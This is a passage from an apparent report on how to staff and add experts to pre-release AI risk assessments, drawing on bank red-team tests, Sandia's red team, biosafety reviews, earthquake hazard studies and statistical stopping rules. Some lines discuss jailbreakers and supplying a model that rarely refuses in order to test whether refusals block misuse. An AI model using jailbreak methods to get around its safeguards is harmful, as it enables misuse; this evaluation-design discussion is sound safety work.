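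Testers who are stuck can also get a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network they failed to enter. The red team's plan lists the leg-ups it may need, with deadlines. If the team reaches a deadline without enough progress, the control team provides the help and records it. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over the flag itself or switch off the bank's defences. Leg-ups let the testers examine the later stages of an attack even if they couldn't complete the first, with a record of where they needed help.

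These deadlines are triggers (conditions written down in advance) for giving testers help, not for recruiting new ones. Help might often be the better response in AI assessments too. For example, RAND added jailbreakers to its study of biological attacks. If the developer had been willing to supply a version of the model that rarely refused, RAND could have given that to an existing team instead. This would have tested whether refusals were the obstacle without adding people whose skills differed in other ways.

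An uplift study would have to use leg-ups carefully, because similar help made the success rates in the Los Alamos pilot harder to interpret. Researchers could reduce that problem by offering both groups the same help and reporting separately how far participants got without it.

Testers sometimes find promising attack routes outside the agreed scope, and the Bank of England encourages banks to save these for later tests. At the final review, the testers also say what else they think they could have achieved with more time and resources. If they have not finished the agreed scenarios, the organisers should consider an extension.

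Investigating a discovery later keeps the project on schedule, but it suits banks better than AI developers. A bank is already running the system, so it faces the risk whether or not the testers investigate further. A developer that finds signs of a dangerous capability before release can still hold the model back. If it releases the model and leaves the question for its next assessment, it may expose the public to a new risk.

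### Sandia's core team and its specialists

Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, developed its security assessment method, IDART (Information Design Assurance Red Team), in the mid-1990s. It uses the method mainly on systems still in development. An older magazine article, AFCEA's *Information Systems See Red*, describes a core group of about 20 people who could call on more than 120 specialists elsewhere at Sandia. A typical team had three to five core members and one to three people from the customer, and an assessment usually took 8 to 12 weeks.

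Ruth Duggan, who managed the programme, explained why the team uses specialists: "As an adversary, I can't learn everything". A real attacker would hire the missing expertise, so the team brings it in too. To assess a power plant, for example, the team would ask Sandia's energy systems experts how the equipment works, then brainstorm attacks with them.

Sandia National Laboratories still works this way. Its *Information Design Assurance Red Team* describes assessors supplementing their own skills with help from subject experts across the laboratory. According to its *Cooperative Adversarial Security Assessments*, the team draws on specialists "when necessary", particularly for unusual systems such as those used in space.

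This is good evidence that a small core team can work with a large pool of specialists, but weaker evidence for choosing the specialists after seeing early results. In Duggan's example, the team can tell before any testing that it needs energy experts, because of what the customer requested. Sandia does not say how often a finding partway through leads the team to call in someone from another field.

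The method does give the team a chance to notice such a need. The assessors first study how the system works, then identify "nightmare consequences" and look for weaknesses that could cause them. Sandia gives the example of a coal-fired power plant where attackers disable the equipment that cleans the smoke. The plant could still generate electricity, but its owners might have to shut it down for environmental reasons. An assessor who thought of this attack would want to ask someone who knows the emissions rules, and few computer security teams would have included that person from the start.

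Specialists at Sandia National Laboratories already work for the same organisation, an advantage that AI assessments often lack. Even so, in 2019 Sandia called the time and availability of subject experts the most pressing issue for its assessments. A list of willing experts is therefore of little use as a reserve unless the organiser has also booked some of their time. Paying a few specialists to keep two days free in a particular week might help more than adding dozens of names to the list.

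Some of Sandia's other advice does not fit new AI models well. Sandia suggests looking for alternatives to its assessments when there are too many unknowns about the target, which fairly describes an untested frontier model. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a course based on Sandia's experience, gives a similar warning about systems whose operating environment is unknown.

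For red teaming that maps possible attacks by formal analysis, the course also recommends that teams "err on the side of breadth rather than depth" and add depth in later rounds. The same reasoning applies to a short, broad first probe of an AI model. Specialists join once there are fewer unknowns, when their time is less likely to be wasted.

### Would a new team find different flaws?

Adding testers in stages helps only if the later ones find something new. *Red Team Methodology*, an explanation of Sandia's approach, gives an example with two teams and three attackers. Team A can imitate attackers A and B, while Team B can imitate only attacker B. Neither team can imitate attacker C, and doing so may take two or more teams working together.

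If a bank had already used Team A in this example, hiring Team B would not let it imitate any new attackers. Team B could still find flaws that Team A had missed, because a team does not use all its skills in every assessment. An organiser therefore has to decide whether an AI panel lacks a skill or just needs a second look. The new expert's field matters a great deal if a skill is missing, but another capable person from the same field may be enough for a second look.

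The ECB highly recommends changing firms for every test, because a new firm may bring a fresh outlook and different methods. It says its guidance draws on experience from numerous tests. That experience deserves some weight, but a count of the flaws that returning and new firms each found in the same systems would be much stronger evidence.

Such a count would be difficult to make. In 2019, Sandia National Laboratories also listed inconsistency between red teams as a problem, including in their findings and supporting data. If a second team reports twice as many flaws as the first, it may be more skilled, or it may have split what the first team recorded as one flaw into several. A fair comparison would need both teams to test the same version of the system and record their findings in the same way.

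Returning teams cause a different problem because they learn from each assessment. *Red Team Methodology* points out that this learning is usually welcome but sometimes interferes with the question an assessment is meant to answer. If a team breaks into a system faster the second time, the system may be weaker, or the team may remember the way in. Similarly, when experts who tested one AI model return to test its successor, the new model may seem more helpful partly because the experts have had practice.

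An organiser who can afford a second team could have it work without seeing the first team's findings. The organiser could then see which flaws only the second team reported, and use the overlap between the two lists to estimate roughly how much both had missed. Reading the first team's report would save the second team time, but might lead it to search in the same places.

### A flag is easier to check than an opinion

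In a bank test, it is usually clear whether a late specialist helped, because the testers have aLog of every step and a definite goal, the flag. Afterwards the bank's defenders compare that log with their own records, and both sides go through the attack together. Anyone who doubts the result can ask to see the steps again, regardless of when the tester who found the way in joined.

Assessments of catastrophic misuse rarely have a flag like this. Researchers can't check a plan for a biological weapon by building and using the weapon, so they have to use substitutes, such as having novices produce a harmless virus or asking experts to score written plans. If a biologist joins late and considers a plan feasible when the others did not, the biologist may have noticed something important or may just grade generously. The organisers then have to work out which, as RAND found with the plan that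 only half its graders had scored.

Security testing therefore gives more support for adding people late to probe a model than for adding them late to grade. A late prober can produce something others can examine and try themselves, such as a method for getting around a safeguard, while a late grader mainly produces a judgement. Like a flag, the results of tests of an AI model's hacking ability are largely easy to check, since a participant in RAND's hacking trial either completed a simulated attack or didn't. Deciding how much harm criminals could do with the same ability still takes judgement.

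Testers who capture a flag at a bank prove that there is a way in. If they fail, the bank may still be unsafe, because testers have limited time and must obey the law, while real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore it. TIBER-EU avoids part of this difficulty by not giving banks a pass or a fail. An AI developer has to decide whether to release the model, so it also has to decide what a failed attempt means.

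Banks can also predict which specialists they need more easily than AI developers can. A bank can give the intelligence provider a technical description of every system in the test, so if one runs on a mainframe, the testers know to find a mainframe specialist. A developer has no comparable list of what its new model can do.

An AI developer also has less time. The ten weeks that CBEST sets aside for intelligence are about as long as the interval between the releases of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. A developer working at that pace would have to start its first probe on an early version of the model. It would also need contracts with the specialists it was most likely to need before it had the results, much as the banks do with their testers.

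## What do biosafety and other hazard assessments show about adding experts later?

People who judge laboratory safety or earthquake risk rarely have anything like a bank test's flag to show whether an expert added late was right. Biosafety committees and earthquake studies both handle this by having outside experts supply information and arguments while a standing group makes the decision. Support for this arrangement comes mostly from long use, and very little from measured results.

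### Biosafety committees and their consultants

In the United States, institutional biosafety committees review research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines. The University of Kansas Medical Center's page *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership* quotes the rules, which require at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution. Together, the members must have expertise in the technology and be able to assess its safety and its risks to the public and the environment.

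Virginia Tech's *Policy on Member Appointment* (2011) requires the committee to include someone who knows how to contain plants, plant pathogens or plant pests when certain plant experiments come up. The committee can apply this trigger for adding expertise as soon as it reads the researcher's application. Organisers of AI risk assessments could write similar triggers, but theirs would have to depend on the first probe, because there is no application that lists what a new model can do.

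Committees can also consult outsiders. Cox (2009), in *The Use of Consultants in IBC Application Review*, set out a procedure at Mississippi State University for applications in a field that no committee member knows. ACOM's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Charter* (2021), from a medical college in Alabama, lets the committee use consultants for particular tasks but gives them no vote. A specialist can therefore inform a decision without changing who makes it. In an AI assessment, a specialist could similarly advise the original graders before they score. The same people would then give all the scores, although they might misunderstand or ignore the advice.

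A committee only calls a consultant if it notices that it needs one, and the rules don't show how often committees notice. An experiment in geology gives some reason to worry that they may not. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes how Bond and colleagues created an artificial seismic section (an image of underground rock layers) from a cross-section they knew how to interpret correctly. They showed it to 412 people, from master's students to specialists with more than 15 years' experience. Only 21% identified the correct tectonic setting (the kind of movement that had shaped the rocks), and only 23% found the three main fault strands.

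People's answers also tended to match their specialties. A doctoral student who studied salt structures found a body of salt. An expert in thrust faults, which form when rock is squeezed together, saw only a thrust fault, and an expert in extension, where rock pulls apart, saw only extension. Each had found a familiar explanation, so none had an obvious reason to ask for a different kind of geologist.

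If an organiser picked five of these people at random, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one had the right setting, but only about a 7% chance that most of them did. A larger and more varied panel would therefore help only if it had some way of recognising a good answer held by a minority, which a vote would usually discard. Real panels should do better than this, since geologists normally have drilling results or other surveys to compare with a single image.

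### Boston's laboratory

Boston University had planned since 2003 to build a laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens in a densely populated neighbourhood, with a $120 million federal grant. *NIH to re-review Boston biolab* (Katsnelson, 2008) describes persistent local opposition. NIH and the university had assessed the risks before construction, including a theoretical release of an infectious agent. After a federal court ruling raised environmental safety concerns, NIH did another study and concluded that the site was at least as safe as less populated alternatives.

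Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to check this study. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Research Council Report slams NIH findings on Boston U containment lab* reports that the Council's committee called the draft "not sound and credible" in 2007. According to Boston University's *Scientists Fault Report on NEIDL*, the main reasons were that the study had not adequately identified the worst cases and had too little information to compare the sites.

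In March 2008, NIH set up a new panel to review the laboratory's safety. The panel oversaw another assessment, which the consultancy Tetra Tech carried out with subcontractors. The National Research Council's committee met with the panel at important stages, and in September 2010 the contractors presented their early analyses to the committee. Six weeks later, in *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010), the committee told NIH that it could not endorse the analyses as scientifically sound.

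The committee had recommended in 2008 that NIH begin by describing in words what could go wrong, how likely it was and what the consequences would be. The contractors could then add calculations for the pathogens and accidents that seemed to pose a significant risk, where there were enough data. Tetra Tech did calculations anyway. It lacked some of the figures, so it collected experts' opinions using a version of the Delphi method, which RAND also used for its graders, and put them into the models as if they were data. It did this for 13 pathogens, according to Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks*. The committee thought the exercise would have been unnecessary if the descriptive work had come first. It also wanted real data used wherever they existed, such as published results on how quickly SARS spreads from person to person.

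Consulting experts was therefore part of the problem, and adding more virologists would only have produced more opinions for the same unsuitable purpose. The organisers of an AI assessment could make the same mistake by recruiting someone to estimate how many novices can grow cells in a laboratory, which Active Site's trial has already measured.

In its covering letter, the committee criticises Tetra Tech's methods and model inputs but does not mention a missing specialty. In December 2011, the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* described a nearly finished draft as a substantial improvement. NIH set up the new panel four years and four months before it completed the assessment in July 2012, the date of its *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment Readers Guide* (2012). The panel may well have contributed to the improvement, but the repeated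 outside reviews and the extra time may have too. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the earlier assessment lacked a particular kind of expert.

### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

The Department of Homeland Security planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foreign animal diseases such as foot-and-mouth disease. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) explains that Congress required a risk assessment and withheld construction money until the Council had reviewed it. The assessment covered accidental releases but not terrorism.

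The National Research Council's reviewers found that the first version of the department's assessment, from 2010, did not adequately deal with the special problems of working at the highest level of containment. The Council's *Evaluation of Biosafety Level 4 Assessment* (2012) repeats this criticism. The criticism doesn't show whether the department lacked a specialist in such work. Specialists would have been hard to find, since only three laboratories in the world could already do this kind of research on large animals. But a team with the right specialist can still leave a subject out because its instructions exclude it or it runs out of time.

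Congress ordered a revision and a second review, and again withheld the money. The updated assessment came out in 2012, two years after the original. In the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, the reviewers called it a substantial improvement and noted that it used more conventional methods. They said the analysis was more quantitative and transparent because the department had addressed many of the earlier criticisms. That explanation concerns the method and doesn't show that adding new experts contributed to the improvement.

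Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012) reports that reviewers found the revised assessment still inadequately characterised the risks of running the laboratory. The department had also postponed work on three critical areas until construction began and the laboratory was closer to opening. The National Research Council warned that the assessment might therefore have missed some risks, which could come to light only later.

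In both cases, outside reviewers found the worst problems after someone had written a full assessment. Congress withheld the construction money, so the department could not build the Kansas laboratory first and deal with the problems afterwards. AI developers rarely have two years between models, let alone four, so it makes more sense for them to have outsiders review the plan and the list of experts before the main testing starts, when both are still easy to change.

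### Recruiting from a well-defined question

In 2014, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, published *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment*. Elicitation here means getting careful judgements from people, not results from a model. According to the guidance's summary, the organisers define the problem, then choose the experts and the method, then collect the judgements and document the work. The guidance also identifies who is responsible for managing each phase.

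Defining the problem first matters because a vague question doesn't help an organiser decide whom to recruit. Almost any chemist could seem relevant to "Is this model dangerous in chemistry?" A more specific question is whether someone with one college chemistry course could use the model to make a particular toxic gas from goods on public sale. The expertise needed is then almost obvious: a chemist who has worked with that gas, a teacher who knows what beginners get wrong, and someone who knows which purchases would attract attention.

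Such a list also makes it easier to see when a panel has become unsuitable. If the first probe shows that the model is mediocre at chemistry but very good at finding suppliers, the organiser can rewrite the question, draw up a new list and compare it with the experts already under contract. EFSA's summary has no step for reconsidering the choice of experts once the organisers start collecting judgements. An AI assessment should add one between the first probe and the main testing, because it is much more likely than a food safety assessment to start with the wrong question.

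EFSA still uses the guidance. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes courses that teach the method to EFSA staff and to experts from EU countries. Ten years of use suggests that the method is practical, but does not show that it produces more accurate judgements than a less formal approach would.

### How earthquake studies divide the work

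In the 1980s, two major studies relied on experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored a committee to recommend a better procedure. The procedure is now called SSHAC, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee.

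The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018, describes four levels of study.

| Level | Who makes the judgement | Reviewers | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | About two | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team | Two or more | Individual calls, meetings or emails |
| 3 | A team of five or more, building one model together | Ideally five | Workshops |
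| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each building a model for a facilitator to combine | As in level 3 | Workshops |

Time and cost increase most between levels 2 and 3. The Commission considers levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring, and every American nuclear power plant can now rely on a level 3 study.

The procedure separates three jobs that AI assessments often give to the same person. "Resource experts" present data, including how they were collected and their limits, without arguing about what they mean for the hazard. "Proponent experts" argue for a particular model and defend it against challenges. An integration team then weighs all the data and models and produces the estimate. If the records of an old earthquake are unclear, a resource expert might present the surviving accounts, two proponents might argue for different locations and sizes, and the integration team would decide how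 much weight to give each argument.

A separate review panel follows the study from the start. Its members check that the team has considered the full range of evidence and justified its choices, but they don't have to agree with the result.

### Changing the roster between workshops

A level 3 study has at least three workshops. Before the first, the team may run rough calculations to find which uncertainties affect the hazard most. Resource experts then present the data that bear on those uncertainties, and the team can ask them what other data they know of. If the data have an important gap, the sponsor can pay for new measurements.

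The second workshop brings in proponents of competing models. The review panel sees the invitation list beforehand and can suggest additional or alternative experts. If an important proponent can't attend, the team leader must make sure the others hear that person's case.

At the third workshop, the integration team presents its preliminary model, with calculations showing which parts matter most. The reviewers, who were only observers at the first two workshops, now question the team directly. The team then revises the model and briefs the reviewers again before the final calculations.

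Most outside experts attend one or perhaps two workshops, while members of the integration team attend all of them. The team can therefore use what it learns at one workshop to decide whom to invite to the next, and the same people still make the final judgement. Team membership can change, though, because the leader must remove anyone who is unqualified or persistently biased and can't correct the problem.

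This arrangement can avoid the voting problem in the geology experiment. A lone proponent with the right interpretation doesn't have to outvote four colleagues, because the team must consider the argument and explain in writing why it excluded any model. The team could still reject the interpretation, but the reviewers would see the reasons.

Anthropic's three chemists disagreed sharply about Mythos 5.1, and each had rated a scenario of their own. Under a procedure like SSHAC, they would present their transcripts and argue for their ratings before a small group that had not done the testing. A fourth chemist who joined late could challenge the others' reasoning, and the group would weigh that challenge. This would be the chemist's main contribution, and it would be easier to assess than one more rating added to an average.

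The comparison is limited because everyone on a seismic integration team knows something about earthquakes, so the team can usually follow what a visiting expert tells it. An AI assessment might begin with biologists and then find that the model is unusually helpful with radiological weapons. If a radiochemist and a nuclear engineer disagreed, the biologists could be unable to tell who was right. The group making the judgement would then need a new member rather than a visiting expert.

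The Commission also warns about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an early number. It recommends presenting early calculations in relative terms, so the team can see which issues matter without learning the actual hazard. It also advises against documenting the preliminary model in detail, because people are reluctant to change something they have worked hard to write up. Organisers of AI risk assessments could similarly show graders who join late the important transcripts but withhold the earlier scores.

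### How well tested is the procedure?

The Commission calls its own descriptions of the four levels "clearly subjective and based on experience". It interviewed 27 practitioners for the 2018 guidelines, including two of the guidelines' six authors. USGS's earlier set of lessons, *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, drew on 2009 workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers, including four who had helped write the original procedure. These people know best what is practical, but they also have reasons to think well of a method they helped create.

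The disagreement between the two 1980s studies suggests a more direct test. Two teams could follow the procedure separately for the same site, with different outside experts, and compare their estimates. Close agreement would show that the result didn't depend much on which experts each team invited, although both could still be wrong. The Commission also expects higher-level studies to last longer before they need revision. Researchers could check this by counting how many studies at each level later needed substantial changes, accounting for how much new evidence had appeared.

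The Nuclear Regulatory Commission continues to rely on structured expert judgement and published further advice in 2024, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*. Regulators' continued use of such methods is a good reason to try the division of roles in AI assessments, but it doesn't show how many errors the division would prevent.

### A smaller version for AI assessments

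A full level 3 study would be too slow for most AI releases. The Commission suggests at least four working meetings for the integration team, each usually lasting three to five days. Four meetings would take 12 to 20 days, and the study also needs time for workshops, contracts and scheduling.

Level 2 is a more realistic model for adding an expert late. The team contacts outside experts individually, writes up each conversation and asks the expert to confirm in writing that the record is accurate. The Commission recommends paying these experts, because payment helps keep them involved until they have checked the record. For an AI assessment, it might be enough to pay a specialist for an hour's call about one puzzling transcript and agree on a written note of what they said.

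The Commission's advice on updating old studies is also useful for a developer that releases models often. When new evidence appears, a small team with its own reviewers first does a level 1 study and compares the result with the old study. If little has changed, the old study remains in use. If the only important change is that new earthquakes have been added to the catalogue, the sponsor can revise just the parts that depend on it, using a level 2 or 3 study. If much of the old study is no longer sound, the sponsor replaces it with a new one at level 3 or 4.

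An AI developer could use its first probe in the same way. Two people would compare the new model's early results with its predecessor's assessment. If only the chemistry results had changed, the developer could keep most of the old panel and recruit more chemists. If the new model could run laboratory equipment on its own, the old threat models might no longer apply, and the developer would need to reconsider the whole panel. The two people would have blind spots, so they should come from different fields. Even at level 1, the Commission insists on more than one reviewer, partly to cover more kinds of expertise.

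## When is one more expert worth recruiting?

Another expert is worth recruiting if the panel has probably missed something and finding it could change the decision. Organisers can make rough numerical estimates of both, using methods mainly from software testing, ecology and decision theory. There is little direct evidence of how well these methods work for staffing AI assessments.

### How much has the panel missed?

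Suppose each tester has the same probability, p, of noticing a particular flaw, and the testers work independently. The chance that all n testers miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, a formula called the discovery curve. If p is 0.31 for every flaw, one tester finds 31% of the flaws on average, two find 52% and five find 84%.

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this curve to 11 studies of computer interfaces, in which people looked for features that made the programs hard to use. The average p was 0.31, but p varied a lot. For a suite of office programs it was only 0.12, so five people would find less than half of the problems.

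Nielsen and Landauer also used the curve to decide when to stop adding evaluators. In one example, finding a problem was worth $15,000 and each extra evaluator cost $600. With their average figures, the 16th evaluator would find about $730 worth of problems and the 17th about $500 worth, so the project should stop at 16. Doubling the value of each problem would justify only two more evaluators, because each one finds far fewer new problems than the one before.

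The curve overestimates the share of flaws found when some flaws are much harder to find than others. In an invented example, half the flaws have a p of 0.60 and the other half a p of 0.02. The average is still 0.31, but five testers would find only 54% of the flaws, instead of the 84% the curve predicts. They would find almost all the easy ones and miss about nine in ten of the hard ones.

### Counting what only one tester found

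Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. One of their methods, Chao2, allows some species to be harder to find than others. It is based on the idea that if many species turned up in only one trap, there are probably others that turned up in none (Chao and Colwell, 2017, *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*).

For an AI assessment, the testers take the place of the traps and their findings take the place of the species. The estimated number of unseen findings is

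((T − 1) / T) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

where T is the number of testers, Q1 is the number of findings that exactly one tester reported, and Q2 is the number that exactly two reported.

Suppose five testers report 30 different findings, of which 12 were each reported by only one tester and 6 by exactly two. The formula gives 0.8 × 144 / 12, or 9.6 unseen findings, so the panel has found about three quarters of the estimated total of 39.6.

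The five testers made 12 findings that only one of them noticed, an average of 2.4 each, so a sixth tester should add about 2.4 new ones. The number of findings that two testers shared suggests that any one tester had about a 25% chance of noticing each of the 12. If the unseen findings are equally easy to notice, there must be about 2.4 / 0.25 = 9.6 of them for the sixth tester to find 2.4. They are probably harder to notice, in which case there are more of them, so the Chao2 estimate is a lower bound.

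The estimate of unseen findings is also imprecise. In this example, Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 37. Another of their formulas suggests that about four more testers would bring the panel to 90% of the estimated total. That could be a reasonable basis for a budget, but it would not justify telling a regulator that the panel has found 90% of the dangers.

### What the count leaves out

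Chao2 can only estimate what more testers of the same kind would find. Suppose one of the five testers is a radiochemist who made all 12 of the single-tester findings and shares no findings with the others. The other four testers then have 18 findings, each reported by at least two of them, and Chao2 estimates that this group has missed nothing. No estimate is possible for radiochemistry, which has only one tester. The figure of 9.6 combines the two fields, so it is not a usable estimate for either. Organisers should therefore check who made the single-tester findings before using the formula.

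Nielsen and Landauer's data include evaluations by three separate groups of a telephone banking system with 16 known usability problems. On average, one person without usability training found 22% of the problems, one usability specialist found 41%, and one "double specialist", who also knew about telephone interfaces, found 60%. When Nielsen and Landauer fitted the curve to the non-specialists' results, it levelled off at 12 problems. Someone with only those results could have concluded that the search was nearly complete, even though a quarter of the problems were still missing.

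The fitted curves suggest that about seven non-specialists would find as many problems as one double specialist. No number of non-specialists would match two double specialists, who would find about 13 problems. If the same were true of an AI assessment, adding more of the existing kind of tester would be a poor substitute for a specialist, even if the testers were free. But this is a single old example, and the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 suggests that an AI model can narrow the gap between generalists and specialists.

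Testers also need to work independently. If the five testers in the invented case had compared notes, some might have repeated each other's findings. If four of the 12 single-tester findings had each gained a second reporter this way, Q1 would fall to 8, Q2 would rise to 10, and the estimate would drop from 9.6 to about 2.6, although nobody had found anything new. Organisers should therefore count the findings before the testers talk to each other.

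Some testers are also consistently better than others. Nielsen and Landauer cite a correlation of 0.57 between the numbers of problems that the same people found in two studies. A sixth tester who is much weaker than the first five will add less than the formula predicts.

Finally, the formula counts a trivial finding and a catastrophic one equally. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) reports that serious problems are easier to find than minor ones in usability testing. This may not be true of AI models, where a dangerous answer might depend on an unusual series of questions that only a specialist would ask. Organisers can count the serious findings separately, but there will be few of them. If there were five serious findings, four found by only one tester each and one found by two, Chao2 would estimate 6.4 unseen serious findings, with a 95% interval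 from about 1 to 52.

### A stopping rule for AI tests

Organisers who recalculate such an estimate after every test and stop as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop too early because of luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next session with an AI system will produce a new kind of failure. Developers can check this limit as often as they like and stop when it is low enough, while keeping the chance of stopping too early below a level they choose in advance.

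Li and colleagues tested the method on sessions drawn at random from records of about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A version that used a cheap automatic judge, with occasional checks, needed reliable labels for only 896 sessions, but it needed 8,943 sessions in total. This would be a good trade for an assessment in which computing is cheap and experts' time is scarce.

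A small expert panel cannot produce numbers like these. Even a simple one-time test needs about 300 sessions in a row without a new failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new failure in any session is below 1%. The sessions also have to resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and nobody knows how often terrorists will ask a model about radiological weapons. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure does, and that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from an extremely rare event with unlimited consequences.

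*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts situations that a system has met too few times as well as those it has never met. A panel could similarly treat a field with one expert as thinly covered, especially since nobody else on the panel could catch that expert's mistakes.

### Could the expert change the decision?

A panel may have missed a great deal that doesn't matter. Decision theorists define the value of information as the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss if someone made the best use of it, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains. For recruitment, this gives a simple rule. Hire the expert if

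q × L > C + D

where q is the chance that the expert's work will correctly change the decision, L is the loss that the change would avoid, C is the cost of the expert, and D is the cost of any delay.

Suppose a company is about to release a model and is considering adding a radiochemist to its assessment panel. All the figures are invented. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious radiological capability, an 80% chance that the existing panel would miss it, a 50% chance that the radiochemist would find it, and a 50% chance that the company would act on the finding. Multiplying these gives a q of 2%. If acting would avoid a loss of $50 million, the radiochemist's work is worth $1 million. Her fee is $40,000 and a week's delay costs $500,000, which together come to less than $1 million, so the company should hire her.

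By breaking q into parts, the company can see what else it could improve. If it committed in advance to acting on a confirmed finding, the last probability would rise from 50% to 100% and the radiochemist's work would be worth twice as much. The company should also allow for false alarms. A 5% chance that she raises one and causes a needless $2 million delay adds $100,000 to the expected cost, which is not enough to change the answer here.

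The same reasoning can rule out an expert quickly. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for businesses, treats the value of perfect information as the most a trial could be worth. Similarly, if an infallible radiochemist would not be worth the money, there is no need to estimate how good a real one is. The framework also advises against a pilot whose expected information is worth less than its cost, unless there is another stated reason to run it.

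Under this rule, information that cannot change the decision has no value. For example, a low score for Mythos 5.1 from a fourth chemist would only have supported the decision Anthropic had already made.

L is the hardest number to estimate. If the possible loss is a pandemic costing $1 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is worth $1 million, and the rule would justify hiring almost anyone. The rule is more useful for comparing candidates. If two experts would help prevent the same harm, L is the same for both, and the organisers can compare how much each adds to q for the money and time they require.

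Organisers should also compare experts with less demanding tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that an evaluation is necessary only if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. In the invented case of the failed experiments, an afternoon of reruns explained more than a virologist would have. According to the article, comparing the informational value of evaluations needs more research, so organisers who use the rule today have to guess at that value.

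### Why a similar expert adds so little

Experts who trained in the same field tend to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of such experts gives only as much information as a smaller group of independent ones. If n equally accurate experts each estimate a quantity, and any two experts' errors have correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent experts.

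If the errors of five virologists had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the five would be worth only 1.67 independent experts. A sixth virologist would raise this to 1.71, and no number of them could raise it above 2. A sixth expert whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.67, if the organisers gave that expert's estimate enough weight. An expert from another field may therefore be worth much more than a sixth virologist, even if the two are equally accurate.

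This formula applies to estimating quantities, such as the share of novices who would complete a task. Probing is different because one person's discovery can be enough, no matter how many colleagues missed it. Shared training still matters, because people who learned the same methods may try the same attacks.

### A fixed panel or a reserve?

Organisers who don't know which field matters can fill every place at the start or keep some in reserve until after the first probe. An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Exactly one of four fields contains a serious problem, and each field is equally likely to be the one. The organisers can afford four places. A specialist has a 50% chance of finding the problem if it is in their field, and no chance otherwise.

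The best fixed panel has one specialist from each field. One of them is certain to be in the right field, so the panel succeeds with probability 0.50.

With a reserve, the organisers use one place on a probe that identifies the right field 80% of the time, then hire three specialists in that field. If the field is right, the chance that all three miss the problem is 0.5³, or 0.125. The chance of success is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.70.

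Late recruits may not arrive in time, however. The table shows how quickly the advantage shrinks.

| Chance that a late recruit arrives in time | Success if recruits are delayed separately | Success if one delay affects all three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The reserve does better than the fixed panel if each recruit has more than about a 56% chance of arriving in time. If all three recruits depend on the same step, such as a contract or a security check, the chance has to be above 71%. Signing contracts in advance, as in the bank tests, would reduce the risk of recruits arriving late.

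Even if every recruit arrives on time, the reserve loses its advantage when the probe identifies the right field less than 57% of the time. Choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, so a probe can do better than chance and still be too inaccurate to justify the reserve.

A less obvious assumption is that the three specialists search independently. If they all use the same methods, the second and third may find nothing that the first missed. The reserve would then succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, worse than the fixed panel. Organisers who hire several specialists in one field should therefore choose people with different training or give them different approaches to try.

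Prior knowledge also weakens the case for a reserve. If biology had a 70% chance of being the right field and the others 10% each, a fixed panel of three biologists and one other specialist would succeed with probability 0.66, almost as good as the 0.70 from following the probe. But the example assumes that the organisers have listed every field that might matter. If there were a 20% chance that the problem lay in a fifth field, the fixed panel's chance of success would fall to 0.40. A probe broad enough to detect the fifth field would keep more of its value, and this is probably the best argument for staged recruitment.

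### Which expert should come next?

Organisers can choose late recruits one at a time. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies how to choose experts this way. Its "experts" are computer methods for suggesting faults that might bring down a power grid. The operator may have only minutes to simulate more than 100,000 possible faults, so it wants to use whichever method is most likely to suggest a dangerous fault it hasn't already found.

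Bubeck and colleagues' algorithm estimates each expert's chance of finding a new dangerous fault. It counts the dangerous faults that only that expert has reported, and only once, then divides by the number of times it has asked that expert. It adds a bonus for experts it has rarely asked, because a poor early record may be bad luck. Bubeck and colleagues proved that asking the expert with the highest chance of a new discovery is the best policy if the experts' discoveries don't overlap and their true chances are known.

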